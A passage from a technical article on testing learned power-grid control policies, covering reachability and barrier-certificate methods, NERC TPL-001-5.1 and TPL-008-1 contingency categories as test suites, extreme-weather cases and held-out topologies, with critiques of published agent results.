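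Twelve states is very small for a grid. The linearized IEEE 9-bus model in *Beyond Binary Controllability* (Albustami, Taha and Kazma, 2026) already has 12 dynamic states. CORA, a general reachability toolbox, took about 13.5 seconds on average to compute that model's reachable sets over a 10-second horizon, and the final sets contained between 6,865 and 34,057 vectors. The same computation failed on the 39-bus and 200-bus models. All these models were linear, which is the easiest case, and had no learned controller.

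The settings partly explain the failure. CORA's sets had hundreds or thousands of vectors per state, whereas the zonotope calculation that certified the nonlinear 39-bus case capped them at 50 per state. A lower cap saves time but loosens the enclosure.

*Beyond Binary Controllability* also shows how to avoid building the reachable set. Its method calculates only how far the set extends in chosen directions, which took less than 2 seconds on each of the three grids. The paper used it to find out whether bounded controls can bring the grid to a desired state, but checking limits also involves only a few directions, one for each limit. The method could therefore suit a policy that is close to linear.

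### Why switching, trips and long horizons are hard

All these methods rely on nearby states behaving in similar ways. A topology policy breaks this assumption because it picks the action with the highest score. If the enclosure contains some states where "open line 7" scores highest and others where "do nothing" does, the tool has to follow both cases, and the grid's equations differ between them from then on. Two possible actions at every five-minute step give 4,096 sequences after an hour. The tool can merge branches that end in the same topology, but a single enclosure around several histories is looser than a separate enclosure around each.

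Contingencies add more branches. If any one of 20 lines may fail at any of the 288 steps in a day, there are 5,760 cases, not counting the branches from the policy's own choices.

Protection relays cause a similar split because a relay trips a line or generator when a measurement crosses a threshold. An enclosure that straddles the threshold contains states in which the relay has tripped and states in which it hasn't. Suppose a relay in the frequency example sheds load when the frequency falls 0.15 Hz below nominal. The enclosure of radius 0.18 crosses the threshold, so the tool would have to model load shedding that can't happen. The enclosure of radius 0.08 doesn't reach the threshold, so the analyst can leave the relay out of the model. Proving that no relay operates is often easier than modelling what happens after one does.

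Albustami, Taha and Johnson simulate a generator trip by switching to a second set of equations at a known time. Their theory doesn't cover trips that depend on the state, or the hard limits inside voltage regulators and governors, and they designed their scenarios to avoid reaching those limits. Severe faults often drive equipment to such limits, so omitting them is a serious gap for an emergency controller.

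At 4 seconds of computing for each 20-millisecond step, analysing one hour of operation on the 39-bus system would take more than 8 days. Each step also adds a little overestimation, which carries into the next step, so errors build up over long horizons. The frequency example avoids this buildup only because the policy shrinks the reachable set faster than the errors enlarge it.

If a policy gives advice every five minutes, the analyst can usually leave out the fast dynamics and use power flow at each step, as in the earlier requirement for topology policies. This is reasonable if the grid settles between steps, which needs separate evidence. Analyzing an emergency controller requires the full dynamic model, but only over a period of seconds.

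### Splitting the grid and working backwards

Decomposing a large model into smaller parts reduces the computation needed to find its reachable sets. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, the computation required by the standard zonotope method grows with the fifth power of the number of states. At that rate, splitting a 100-state model into five 20-state parts would reduce the computation by a factor of 625.

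The parts still influence one another through the lines between them, so the analyst assumes a range for the power and voltage at each boundary, computes each part's reachable set separately, and then checks that the results stay within the assumed ranges. Computing the parts separately again ignores the dependence between them, which can cause false alarms. A policy that reads measurements from the whole grid makes this worse because it links all the parts directly. The grid is much easier to split when the policy acts on local measurements.

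Backward reachability starts from the states that break a limit and runs the model in reverse to find every state from which some disturbance could lead there. The remaining states are safe to start from. In the frequency example, a state can exceed 0.2 Hz at the next step only if $0.5|x| + 0.03 > 0.2$, so $|x|$ must already exceed 0.34 Hz. Every state within the limit is therefore safe, not just those within 0.1 Hz. An operator can monitor in real time whether the grid is in the safe region, and hand control to the fallback when it leaves.

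The most accurate backward methods divide the state space into a grid of points, and Zhang and colleagues put their practical limit at about four state variables. On the one-generator model, which has two, the grid method, a zonotope method and a search for a barrier function gave consistent safe regions. Zonotope methods can handle more state variables, but they err on the side of caution by overestimating the set of dangerous states, so the safe region they compute is too small.

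A barrier certificate proves safety over an unlimited time horizon. It is a function $B$ that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one, and no trajectory can go from a state where $B \le 0$ to one where $B > 0$. For the frequency example, $B(x) = x^2 - 0.01$ works because every step that starts within 0.1 Hz ends within 0.08 Hz. Finding such a function for a large grid is hard, and some researchers train a neural network to represent it. Albustami, Taha and Johnson cite a reinforcement learning controller for transient stability whose learned barrier function was checked only empirically.

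The same reasoning can remove the need to follow a topology policy through all 288 steps. The operator approves a list of topologies, including some with a line already out, and the action filter blocks any switching that would produce a topology not on the list. The developer then only has to prove that, from any approved topology and for any loads and generation in the envelope, the policy's action leads in one step to an approved topology in which the grid is within its limits and passes the N-1 check. Every later step starts from a state that the proof covers. With 30 approved topologies and 20 lines, this requires at most 630 flow matrices, because each topology needs one with no line lost and one for each possible line loss. If a failure produces a topology that isn't on the list, the guarantee no longer holds and the operators take over. If the policy also redispatches, the approved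 set must include a range of generator outputs that its actions can't leave.

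## Turning the contingency list of a planning standard into a test suite

The one-step proof for a topology policy covers the loss of one line. Grids also lose generators, busbars and several lines at once. For most of these losses, a developer has to rely on a stress test, which simulates the policy on a chosen list of severe cases. A developer who writes the list can unintentionally choose cases that the policy handles well, so it is safer to start from a list that someone else wrote for another purpose.

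North American planners can take their contingency list from *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1), a reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It requires them to assess their transmission grids every year against set kinds of failure. This version took effect on 1 July 2023 and was still in force in early October 2026. A successor, TPL-001-6, covers wind, solar and battery plants that connect through power electronics. Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, reports that the successor received 87.5 percent approval in an industry ballot and that NERC's board is due to vote on it in October 2026. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives 4 November 2026 as the deadline for filing it with the federal regulator, FERC. Version 5.1 took effect three years after FERC approved it,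 so planners may keep using it for some time.

### The categories in Table 1

The standard's Table 1 sorts failures into planning events, P0 to P7, and extreme events. After a planning event, the grid must remain stable, without a cascade or an uncontrolled split into islands. Equipment must stay within its ratings, and voltages within limits that the planner sets. If the simulated grid fails any of these requirements, the planner must write a corrective action plan. For extreme events, the planner only has to assess the damage and, if there is a cascade, consider ways to make it less likely or less harmful.

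| Category | Starting condition | Event | Interrupting firm transfers or shedding load |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Normal | None | No |
| P1 | Normal | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, shunt device or DC pole | No |
| P2 | Normal | A line section opens without a fault | No |
| P2 | Normal | Fault on a busbar section or inside a breaker | Only at 300 kV or below, or if the breaker is a busbar coupler |
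| P3 | One generator out, then system adjustments | Any P1 loss | No |
| P4 | Normal | Fault, and a breaker that should clear it sticks | Only at 300 kV or below, or if the breaker is a busbar coupler |
| P5 | Normal | Fault, and a protection component without a backup fails | Only at 300 kV or below |
| P6 | One line, transformer, shunt device or DC pole out, then system adjustments | Loss of another one | Yes |
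| P7 | Normal | Loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a DC line | Yes |
| Extreme | Varies | Two losses with no adjustments between them; loss of a whole substation or power station; wildfire; cyber attack | No set limit |

A shunt device is equipment, such as a capacitor, that supports voltage. Firm transfers are deliveries the grid company has committed to carry. "Shedding load" here means cutting off customers whom the fault did not disconnect. If a customer's only line fails, the standard accepts that loss of supply in every category except P0.

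Some of the "no" entries have exceptions. Planners may curtail a firm transfer by redispatching generators that are obliged to respond, if equipment stays within its ratings and no load has to be shed. In limited circumstances and after an open consultation, a planner in the United States may plan to shed up to 75 MW of load for P1, P3 and a line section that opens without a fault.

The list of extreme events includes severe weather, but NERC's *Project 2023-07 Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* describes extreme heat and cold as a gap in the present standards, so the test suite needs separate tests for weather that takes out many lines.

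### From a row to a test

Each row becomes a test once the developer fixes a starting state, a fault, the protection relays' response, when the policy can act and a pass criterion. The table below does this for a policy that gives topology advice every five minutes. It uses the earlier requirement's time limits of 15 minutes above a line's normal rating and 30 minutes to restore N-1 security. The pass criteria for P1 to P7 also include NERC's requirements on stability and voltage.

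| Row | Starting state | Fault and protection | Policy's time to act | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Any topology the policy can leave behind | None | Every 5 minutes for a day | Normal ratings and voltage limits hold |
| P1 | As P0 | Each element in turn, plus whatever relays trip | From the next reading | Emergency ratings hold at once and normal ratings within 15 minutes, with no load shed |
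| P2, P4, P5 | As P0, with the position of every busbar switch | Everything that the relays and backup breakers disconnect | As P1 | As P1, but load may be shed where Table 1 permits it |
| P3, P6 | The grid after the policy has responded to a first loss | Each possible second loss | 30 minutes between losses, then as P1 | P3 as P1; in P6 load may be shed |
| P7 | As P0 | Both circuits at once | As P1 | As P6 |
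| Extreme | As P0 | As listed, with no adjustments between losses | As P1 | None; record the damage and compare it with doing nothing |

Planners test the grid from only a few starting states. The standard requires peak load for two years and off-peak load for one, plus variations in conditions such as load, transfers and generation. These states represent the grid as planners expect to run it. A topology policy may have split several substations before a fault occurs, so its tests have to start from topologies the policy itself produces.

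*Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that a test suite which always starts from the standard topology would miss the conditions in which many failures occur. The paper sorts about 40,000 failures of three agents, including one that does nothing, into five clusters, using Grid2Op's version of the IEEE 118-bus test grid. The largest cluster held 39 percent of the failures. One step before collapse, the grids in that cluster had an average of 5.5 substations switched away from their starting arrangement, while the highest line loading averaged only 103 percent. This doesn't show that switching caused the failures, since an agent switches more when the grid is already in trouble.

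The fault list also depends on the topology. A P2 busbar fault disconnects everything on that section of busbar. If the policy moves three lines to one section, a single fault there disconnects all three. The test program therefore has to rebuild the P2, P4 and P5 lists after every switching action.

The pass criterion for lost load needs to be stricter for a topology policy. Suppose lines A, B and C feed a town that uses 90 MW, and each can carry 100 MW. When A fails, power flowing through the town's substation to other areas overloads a distant line. The policy splits the town's busbars to stop this flow, which leaves half the town on B and half on C. If C fails next, 45 MW of customers lose supply. The standard accepts this kind of loss because the customers' only remaining line has failed, but without the split, B could have supplied the whole town. The developer should therefore count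 all lost load and compare it with the loss under "do nothing".

The standard also requires simulations of the first seconds after a fault. No generator may lose synchronism after a P1 event, and oscillations must die away acceptably for P1 to P7. A policy that acts every five minutes cannot respond in that time, but its earlier actions set the topology in which the fault occurs, so the developer should repeat the stability studies on the topologies the policy creates. An emergency controller has to run inside the simulation, with its real measurement and communication delays.

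### The adjustments between two losses

P3 and P6 deserve the most attention, because the "system adjustments" between the two losses may be the policy's job. In an ordinary study, the planner chooses the adjustments, such as switching or redispatch, and the case passes if suitable ones exist. A test of a policy has to establish whether the policy actually makes them. For each first loss, the developer can:

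1. Remove the element and everything that the relays would trip.
2. Run the policy for the agreed adjustment period and keep whatever grid results.
3. Copy that grid, and remove a different second element from each copy.
4. Run each copy on, with the policy still acting, until the loadings settle or the grid fails.

In the five-line example, the policy opens the weak line after the first loss, so a second loss leaves two strong lines carrying 350 MW each, above their emergency ratings of 320 MW. P6 permits load shedding, and shedding 60 MW in the eastern region would bring both lines back to 320 MW. But operators have no time to shed load by hand once the lines exceed their emergency ratings, so the policy fails unless an automatic scheme does it at once. The earlier remedy, redispatching 70 MW after the first loss, would have kept both lines within their emergency ratings.

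A topology policy can't replace a lost generator's output, so a P3 test needs to state who does and how quickly. Otherwise the simulator's default, which may be to increase all other generators at once, makes the case easier than it would be in reality.

An adjustment counts only if someone can carry it out within the time for which the equipment's rating applies. If there are no adjustments between the two losses in a P6 event, the standard treats them as an extreme event and requires no particular performance. A developer could therefore excuse almost any P6 failure by arguing that the second loss came before the policy had finished its adjustments, so the developer and operator should agree on the length of the adjustment period before testing begins.

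Shorter gaps between losses are still worth simulating and reporting separately. At Grid2Op's default of one substation per step, a response that involves three substations takes at least ten minutes from the first action to the last. The half-finished topology may be weaker than either the old or the new one, so a second loss before the response is complete could do more damage than one before or after it.

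### Failures that the table leaves out

Table 1 describes failures of equipment. A policy adds failures of its own, which need extra rows.

A policy can act wrongly when there is no fault. The closest existing contingency is in P2, where a line section opens without a fault, but a topology policy can do much more than open a line. The developer should start with a healthy grid, force each action the policy can take, and check that the grid stays within its emergency ratings. If it does for every action, no single mistaken command can overload that grid, whatever the cause. Actions that fail are good candidates for a permanent block or for human approval.

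To test the effect of delay, the test program calculates an action from the current measurements and applies it one, two or three steps later. In Grid2Op, a line trips after three consecutive steps above its limit, so if a correct action arrives three steps (15 minutes) late, the line may already have tripped and changed the grid.

To test how the policy handles missing data, the program freezes or removes the measurements from one substation, preferably the one with the fault, because a protection failure and a loss of measurements can have the same cause. NERC lists a single communications system and a single station battery supply among the protection components to consider in P5, and the failure of either could also cut off the measurements that the policy reads. The policy passes if it hands over to its fallback or still keeps the grid within limits.

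Commands can also fail before they take effect. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, found a defect in how agents send actions to Grid2Op. A substation action assigns every connected element to a busbar. If one of those elements was a disconnected line, the simulator rejected the whole action. After a line failed, an agent therefore lost all its substation actions at both ends of that line, where it was likely to need them. Removing the disconnected line from the command raised one existing agent's mean competition score from 37.1 to 39.4, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and finishing every episode scores 80. A test that records rejected commands after each P1 loss would have exposed the problem.

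### How many cases there are

The 118-bus grid has 186 branches (lines and transformers). If we assume each run takes one second of computing, the numbers grow as follows.

| Cases | Runs | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Single branch losses | 186 | 3 minutes |
| Pairs of branches | 17,205 | 4.8 hours |
| Ordered pairs | 34,410 | 9.6 hours |
| Each pair in every hour of a year | 151 million | 4.8 years |
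| Each ordered pair in every hour, with the second loss at any of 12 five-minute steps | 3.6 billion | 115 years |

If nobody adjusts the grid between failures, losing line A and then line B leaves the same grid as losing B and then A, so one power flow calculation covers both orders. The order matters when a policy acts between the failures, because it may split one substation after line A fails and a different one after line B fails.

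The 62 generators in Grid2Op's version of the grid add 15,314 P3 sequences, in which the loss of a generator is followed by the loss of another generator or a branch. Forcing each of the 2,030 actions available to the agent of Hassouna and colleagues, in every hour of a year, would take another 18 million runs.

A thousand processors could run the 151 million cases in under two days, so testing every pair on a grid of this size is possible. The cases in the last row would take the same processors about six weeks, and a regional grid with thousands of branches has hundreds of times as many pairs.

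The developer can save a lot of work by first running the 1.6 million single losses, one for each branch and hour. If the policy takes no action after the loss of A alone or B alone, both orders lead to the same grid and one run is enough. The developer can then reserve runs in both orders for pairs in which at least one loss makes the policy act.

### Screening, and what it can miss

Planners don't simulate every combination in detail either. The standard lets them list the planning events they expect to have more severe effects, as long as they record their reasons. To find those events, they can rank all the candidates with a fast approximate calculation, then run the full AC or dynamic simulation only on those near the top.

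For line losses, the usual fast calculation relies on DC power flow. When line $k$ fails, its flow moves to the other lines in fixed proportions:

$$f_\ell^{\text{after}} = f_\ell + L_{\ell k}\, f_k.$$

Here $f_\ell$ and $f_k$ are the flows before the loss, and $L_{\ell k}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $\ell$. In the five-line example, when a strong line carrying 156 MW fails, two sevenths of its flow moves to each remaining strong line, raising that line's flow from 156 to 200 MW. Soltan, Mazauric and Zussman (2014), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, use the same linear model to calculate the effect of a line failure and build an efficient algorithm from it for following a cascade. The program records the highest loading after each loss and sorts the cases by that value. Cases where voltage is the concern need an AC calculation.

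The shares depend on the topology, and a policy changes the topology. In the town example, a screen of the grid without a policy finds that if any two of the three lines fail, the last one will carry 90 MW, or 90 percent of its limit. With a cut-off at 95 percent, the screen drops all three pairs. That result is correct for the original topology, but the policy changes the topology before the second line fails. With the policy running, losing A and then C blacks out half the town.

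The remedy is to screen the closed loop by running the policy after each first loss, recalculating the shares for the resulting topology, and ranking the second losses on that grid. The ranking should also count customers who lose supply, because a blacked-out substation can reduce line loadings and make a severe case look mild.

A learned ranking could also help. Lehna and colleagues trained models to predict from a grid state whether an agent would fail within 25 minutes, and their best model was right 87 percent of the time. It learned from grids with agents in control, so it could pick out states that a model without an agent would rate as harmless. At that error rate, a developer can use it to choose which cases to run first, but shouldn't use it to exclude any.

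Whatever the screening method, the developer should also test a random sample of the cases it dropped. If all 300 cases in a sample pass, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the dropped cases are failures. One percent of 17,000 pairs is still 170, so this check can reveal a bad screen but can't replace the missing runs.

### How researchers have tested N-1

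Published N-1 tests of topology agents cover much less than Table 1. Hassouna and colleagues' agent is one of the more careful designs. It imitates a search program, but its training target gives some credit to every good action, so the network learns to rank actions rather than pick a single one. None of the search program's simulations included a line failure.

A variant of the agent adds an N-1 check while it runs. It simulates the ten actions that the neural network ranks highest, each with every line out in turn, and chooses the action whose worst case has the lowest loading. If every action leads to an overload in some N-1 case, it instead chooses the one with the lowest loading in the intact grid. Checking ten actions takes about 1,850 power flows, compared with about 376,000 for all 2,030.

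Over 52 test weeks, each repeated with 20 random seeds, the variant had a mean score of 44.4, compared with 43.8 for the same network without the N-1 check. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation across seeds, which was more than 3 for both, and the median score was slightly lower with the check. The paper's significance tests compare the variant with other agents, but not with the same network without the check. These results are weak evidence that the N-1 check improved survival. Survival also doesn't establish N-1 security, because an agent can finish a week after spending days in states where one more failure would have caused a blackout. To judge N-1 security, an operator would want to know how often the agent had to fall back to the intact grid, which the reported scores don't measure.

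The N-1 check also leaves out line 93. Hassouna and colleagues cite the earlier failure analysis by Lehna and colleagues, which found that losing this line always leads to a cascade within three steps. If line 93 stayed on the list, every action would presumably have an overload in its worst case, so the agent would always fall back and the check could not help it choose between actions.

With this exclusion, the developer can claim to have checked only 185 of the 186 branches. The check also omits all 62 generators, whose loss belongs to P1 too. The exclusion is the more serious gap because it removes the most severe line loss on the grid, whereas the standard lets a planner concentrate on the more severe events. Under TPL-001-5.1, a single line whose loss causes a cascade would require a corrective action plan, such as a new line or an operating procedure.

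Hassouna and colleagues' agent can only reconfigure substations and reconnect lines, so "always" may not hold for other kinds of agent. A policy that could also redispatch might keep the flow on line 93 low enough beforehand for the grid to survive its loss. The evidence therefore supports the exclusion only for agents with the same set of actions.

A developer can leave a case out of the agent's decision rule and still run it in the test suite, once with the policy and once with "do nothing". If the grid collapses both times, the weakness is in the grid, and the operator needs a plan for it whether or not the policy is deployed. If more customers lose supply with the policy, the policy has made a known weak point worse. The two runs would also show whether the policy's switching has created a second line as critical as line 93.

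Other researchers cut lines at random. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a 5-bus grid to keep line loadings low, stay close to the standard topology and switch rarely. They compared these agents with one trained on line loading alone. The figures are the average share of a week that the grid survived.

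| Random line losses | Agents with several objectives | Agent with one objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Up to two a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| Up to four a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

The gap is large, and it makes sense that an agent which keeps the grid close to its fully connected form copes better with a lost line. But the multi-objective agents did better with two lost lines a day than with none, and the single-objective agent did better with four than with two. These reversals suggest a lot of random variation, and there were only two test scenarios, repeated with up to 20 seeds. The researchers also picked the longest-surviving policy from each multi-objective set, which gives the multi-objective agents an advantage.

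Random line losses can't establish N-1 security, because they may miss a line whose loss the grid can't withstand. On a five-bus grid, it would be easy to test the loss of every line at every step. Random losses are more useful as a rough test of P6, since a second line may fail while the policy is still responding to the first loss.

### Whether a planning standard suits this purpose

Planners use TPL-001-5.1 to decide whether a future grid has enough lines, transformers and generators, but it was not written to test controllers. Planners study a few load levels, often years ahead, and assume that competent operators will make the adjustments. A policy acts in thousands of ordinary and unusual states that no planning study contains. On this view, a pass would show that the grid is strong but little about the policy.

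Much of this objection is right, and the comparison with "do nothing" is the best protection against it.

In favour of the standard, it is the yardstick that planners already use to decide how much failure a grid must withstand. Their models, contingency lists and voltage criteria exist, and a system operator can compare a policy's results with studies of the same grid that it already trusts. A developer who invents a new set of tests has to defend every threshold in it. The standard also has a place for automatic control. Planners must simulate the expected automatic operation of devices that control the grid, such as transformers that adjust their own voltage. It doesn't mention learned policies, but a policy that acts without human approval has a similar effect on the simulated grid. (Automatic schemes also have rules of their own.)

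The standard is therefore a good source for the list of faults and the pass criteria, but a poor one for the starting states, which the developer has to take from the policy's own operation. Its rule on reusing old studies also suits learned policies. A planner may reuse a study for up to five years if the grid has not changed materially, and for longer with a technical justification. Retraining the policy is a material change to the closed loop by any reasonable reading, so the developer needs a suite that takes little enough compute to rerun for every new version.

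## Testing extreme weather and topologies absent from training

A contingency suite tests how a policy copes with lost equipment, but usually in ordinary weather and on a familiar grid. A live grid may face a heatwave, cold spell, storm or week of little wind that the training data didn't cover. Its connections can also differ from those in the data when crews take a line out for maintenance, a new line enters service or an operator splits a busbar. Researchers call such differences between training and live data distribution shift. Training fits a neural network only where there is data. Beyond that, a ReLU network extrapolates linearly, whether or not the grid behaves that way.

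### Why weather makes outages coincide

Suppose ten lines cross an exposed ridge. Each line has a 0.05 percent daily chance of failing on 360 calm days a year and a 10 percent daily chance on five stormy days, which averages to 0.19 percent a day over the year. A test program that draws independent failures at this average rate produces a day with three or more lines lost about once in 3,600 years. A program that models the storms separately produces such a day about once in three years. Both programs have the same average failure rate, so a developer can match the outage statistics of each line and still almost never test the policy on a storm.

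Weather affects electricity demand and generation at the same time. Heat raises demand for air conditioning and reduces the output of many power stations. Severe cold can freeze equipment and fuel supplies. Wind turbines produce little in calm weather and shut down in very strong wind.

Line ratings fall in hot air because a conductor loses heat more slowly. If cooling is proportional to the difference between the conductor's temperature limit $T_c$ and the air temperature $T_a$, and sunshine and wind are left out, then

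$$I_{\max}(T_a) = I_{\max}(T_0)\,\sqrt{\frac{T_c - T_a}{T_c - T_0}},$$

where $T_0$ is the air temperature for which the engineer set the rating. With a conductor limit of 75 °C and a rating set at 25 °C, a line can carry about 89 percent of its rated current at 35 °C.

Suppose a 35 °C day also raises the transfer in the earlier five-line example by 5 percent.

| Case | Transfer (MW) | Weak line after losing a strong line (MW) | Emergency rating (MW) |
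|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 700 | 100 | 115 |
| Lower ratings only | 700 | 100 | 103 |
| Higher transfer only | 735 | 105 | 115 |
| Both | 735 | 105 | 103 |

The grid fails only when both changes are tested together. Opening the weak line before the loss would prevent this overload, but a policy trained in mild weather may never have needed to do so.

### Building a weather case

1. Choose an event. It can come from the historical record or from a climate model, and the developer should fix the selection rule before seeing how the policy performs. For heat, the rule might be the highest three-day average temperature, and for low wind the lowest weekly output of the wind farms.
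2. Derive the load, generation and ratings for every step. Load follows from past demand at similar temperatures, wind and solar output from the weather at each site, and line ratings from a heat balance like the one above. All of them must come from the same weather record, because drawing each separately would lose the coincidence that makes the event severe.
3. Sample the outages. If $w_i(t)$ is the weather at element $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its failure rate in that weather, the chance that it fails during a step of length $\Delta t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda_i(w_i(t))\,\Delta t}$. The program can draw each element separately, and neighbours will still tend to fail together because they share the same storm. Circuits on shared towers, and power stations with a common gas supply, need joint failures of their own. Repairs should wait until crews could safely work.
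4. Run the policy through the whole event. Three days contain 864 five-minute steps, and the run should begin about a day earlier so that the policy enters the event with a topology of its own making. It should receive the forecasts that were available at the time, not the weather that followed.

The developer then repeats the run with many outage samples, and runs "do nothing" on the same samples. Finding the worst storm takes a deliberate search rather than random sampling.

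Failure rates for step 3 are often hard to find, especially for severe weather that has rarely occurred. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (Jacob, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method for a policy that restores supply on a 123-bus feeder, a local network that delivers power to customers. The program picks one of 25 centres and cuts at least one line, and up to 30 percent of the lines, within a random distance of it. The damage is therefore clustered, as it would be in a storm. But the method doesn't use wind speed, so an operator can't tell how strong a storm the tests represent.

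### What TPL-008-1 requires

NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* (TPL-008-1) partly fills the gap left by TPL-001-5.1. It requires North American planners to assess their systems under extreme heat and cold at least once every five calendar years. The planners in each zone must agree on one heat event and one cold event, each among the 20 most extreme in at least 40 years of temperature data. Events are ranked by the three-day average of daily highs or lows across the zone.

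Planners build a benchmark case from each event by adjusting load, generation, transmission and transfers for the season and temperature. They also build a sensitivity case, which changes at least one of generation, load or transfers. They run power-flow and stability studies on all these cases for three categories in the earlier contingency table: P0 (no contingency), P1 (single losses) and P7 (paired circuits or DC poles). The contingencies are at 200 kV and above.

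If a benchmark case fails P0 or P1, the planner must write a corrective action plan. The planner only has to evaluate and document possible remedies if P7 in a benchmark case, or any of the three categories in a sensitivity case, could cause instability or a cascade. The standard is more lenient than TPL-001-5.1 about shedding load, because a plan for a P1 loss may include it if the planner documents the alternatives.

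The standard's selection rule and adjusted cases are its most useful parts for testing a learned policy, since the developer doesn't choose either. But the standard covers only extreme temperatures, so storms, ice and low wind need separate cases. No event on its list is as severe as a storm that takes out five lines in an afternoon. Planners can also meet the standard with snapshots of the grid, which don't show how a policy's actions build up over three days.

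FERC (2025) approved the standard TPL-008-1 on 20 February 2025. NERC based its library of events on 43 years of weather records, and FERC expects NERC to add projections of future weather to the library. Planners had to divide up responsibilities by 1 April 2026, must choose events and build cases by 1 April 2028, and must meet the contingency and analysis requirements by 1 April 2030 (Texas RE, 2025). ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) lists the standard among those effective on 1 April 2026. In Ontario, each date is three months later (IESO, *Ontario Enforcement Dates for TPL-008-1*).

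As of October 2026, no American planner is yet required to have finished a heat or cold case. FERC strongly encourages early compliance, and some planners may have cases to share, but most developers will probably have to build their own.

### Holding out whole topologies

A developer who splits the data by hour will put 14:00 in training and 14:05 in the test set, with the same topology and almost the same flows. To test an unfamiliar topology, the developer has to keep the whole configuration out of training:

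1. Label every state with the lines in service and the busbar to which each element connects. Two labels that differ only by swapping a substation's busbars count as one.
2. Set aside whole configurations, and delete them from the training data wherever they occur. A simulated outage or the policy's own switching can otherwise bring them back.
3. Set aside whole weather events too. Testing familiar and unfamiliar topologies in familiar and unfamiliar weather gives four results, which help to separate the causes of a failure.

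The developer can simulate a new line by leaving an existing line out of the training grid and restoring it for the test. A fully connected network has a fixed list of inputs, so it needs spare inputs for the restored line. A graph neural network passes information along the grid's connections and can process grids of different sizes.

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, excluded some line outages from training on a 14-bus grid. They defined a full-network regime, a planned-outage regime in which one line stays out throughout, and an unplanned-outage regime in which an opponent cuts a random line for four hours, twice a day. The networks learned from simulation-based experts on the full grid and on six grids that were each missing one line. They held out the grids missing line 1 or line 3.

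The table gives percentages averaged over five trained networks of each type. The accuracy rows show how often a network chose the expert's action. In those rows, the unseen cases have a power line out of service throughout. The last three rows show the share of days the grid survived when the network acted without a simulation check.

| Test | Fully connected network | Graph network with busbar data | Graph network trained on the held-out outages | Do nothing |
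|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar configurations | 76.6 | 78.5 | – | – |
| Accuracy, unseen outages | 34.7 | 65.1 | 80.7 | – |
| Days completed, full network | 96.3 | 96.7 | – | 59.8 |
| Days completed, familiar random outages | 86.3 | 87.8 | – | 46.6 |
| Days completed, unseen random outages | 83.7 | 88.0 | 92.7 | 54.2 |

The fully connected network's accuracy in copying the expert fell by more than half on unseen outages, but the share of days it completed barely changed. De Jong and colleagues note that several actions may work in the same state, so an action that differs from the expert's isn't always bad. A simulation check that replaced harmful actions with "do nothing" raised the graph network's result on unseen outages from 88.0 to 91.5 percent.

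The unseen outages are easier than the familiar ones, since even "do nothing" survives more of those days (last column). This is why the graph network seems to do slightly better on them. It is fairer to compare the net share of the failures under "do nothing" that each network avoids. This share falls from 77 percent on familiar outages to 74 percent on unseen ones for the graph network, and from 74 to 64 percent for the fully connected network. The graph network trained on the held-out outages avoids 84 percent. Unfamiliar topologies therefore do reduce performance, although this isn't visible in the raw survival figures.

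The held-out cases are also close to the training cases. A grid with line 1 out differs by a single line from the full grid, which was in the training data. The test covers only two such outages. The researchers chose the six training outages because the expert performed well on them, so these results provide little evidence about hard configurations. A stronger test would hold out pairs of outages, or an outage combined with busbar splits, and report results by the number of switching changes from the nearest training configuration.

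The test of the restoration policy has a similar weakness. Jacob and colleagues trained on 10,000 outages and tested on three separate sets of 100. No test outage was in the training data, but if the same procedure generated the training and test outages, a test outage may differ from a training outage by only one line. Holding out every outage centred in one district would be a harder test.

### Averages that hide a failing topology

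A policy that fails every day in one of 50 equally common topologies can still complete 98 percent of days. The developer should therefore report a separate result for each topology and each weather event, starting with the worst.

The graph network's 78.5 percent accuracy on familiar configurations is an average of 95.3 percent where no busbar was split and 64.1 percent where one was. Cases with no split made up 46 percent of the test set, and the same network would have scored higher if there had been more of them. A topology policy splits busbars itself, so the lower figure applies to much of its operation.

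*LUMINA* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger change of topology by testing learned models on entire grids left out of their training. The models, which predict optimal power flow rather than control a grid, were trained on one or two of three test grids, with 30, 57 and 118 buses, and tested on another. The violation score combines all limits and adjusts for grid size, so it can't be read in megawatts.

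| Training grids | Test grid | Violation score, trained for accuracy only | Violation score, trained with a penalty on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57 | 2.06 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 118 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
| 57 and 118 | 30 | 2.29 | 0.24 |
| 30 and 118 | 57 | 1.48 | 0.02 |
| 30 and 57 | 118 | 12.26 | 0.91 |

The penalty helped in every case, but no model reached zero. Li and colleagues conclude that training on several grids helps a model transfer to new ones, but their figures for the 118-bus grid are mixed. Adding the 57-bus grid to the training data more than tripled the score of the model trained only for accuracy.

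*LUMINA* also includes stress tests of load and grid structure. Errors grew with total load in all the designs tested, and most sharply in simple graph networks that treat every kind of component alike. Across grids of up to 2,000 buses, the error at a bus correlated with its number of connections (0.51), which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. But the dataset contains only load patterns for which a conventional solver had found a permitted dispatch. The tests therefore don't cover cases where extreme weather leaves a grid with no permitted dispatch.

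The researchers recommend reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles of violations for each operating regime to expose rare bad cases. The restoration results show why averages aren't enough. On the first test set, the better policy supplied an average of 68 percent of demand, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Both policies faced the same 100 outages, and the better one earned the higher reward in 83 of them, so the spread doesn't undermine the comparison. But an operator also needs to know which outages left most customers without power.

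### Leaving out "do nothing"

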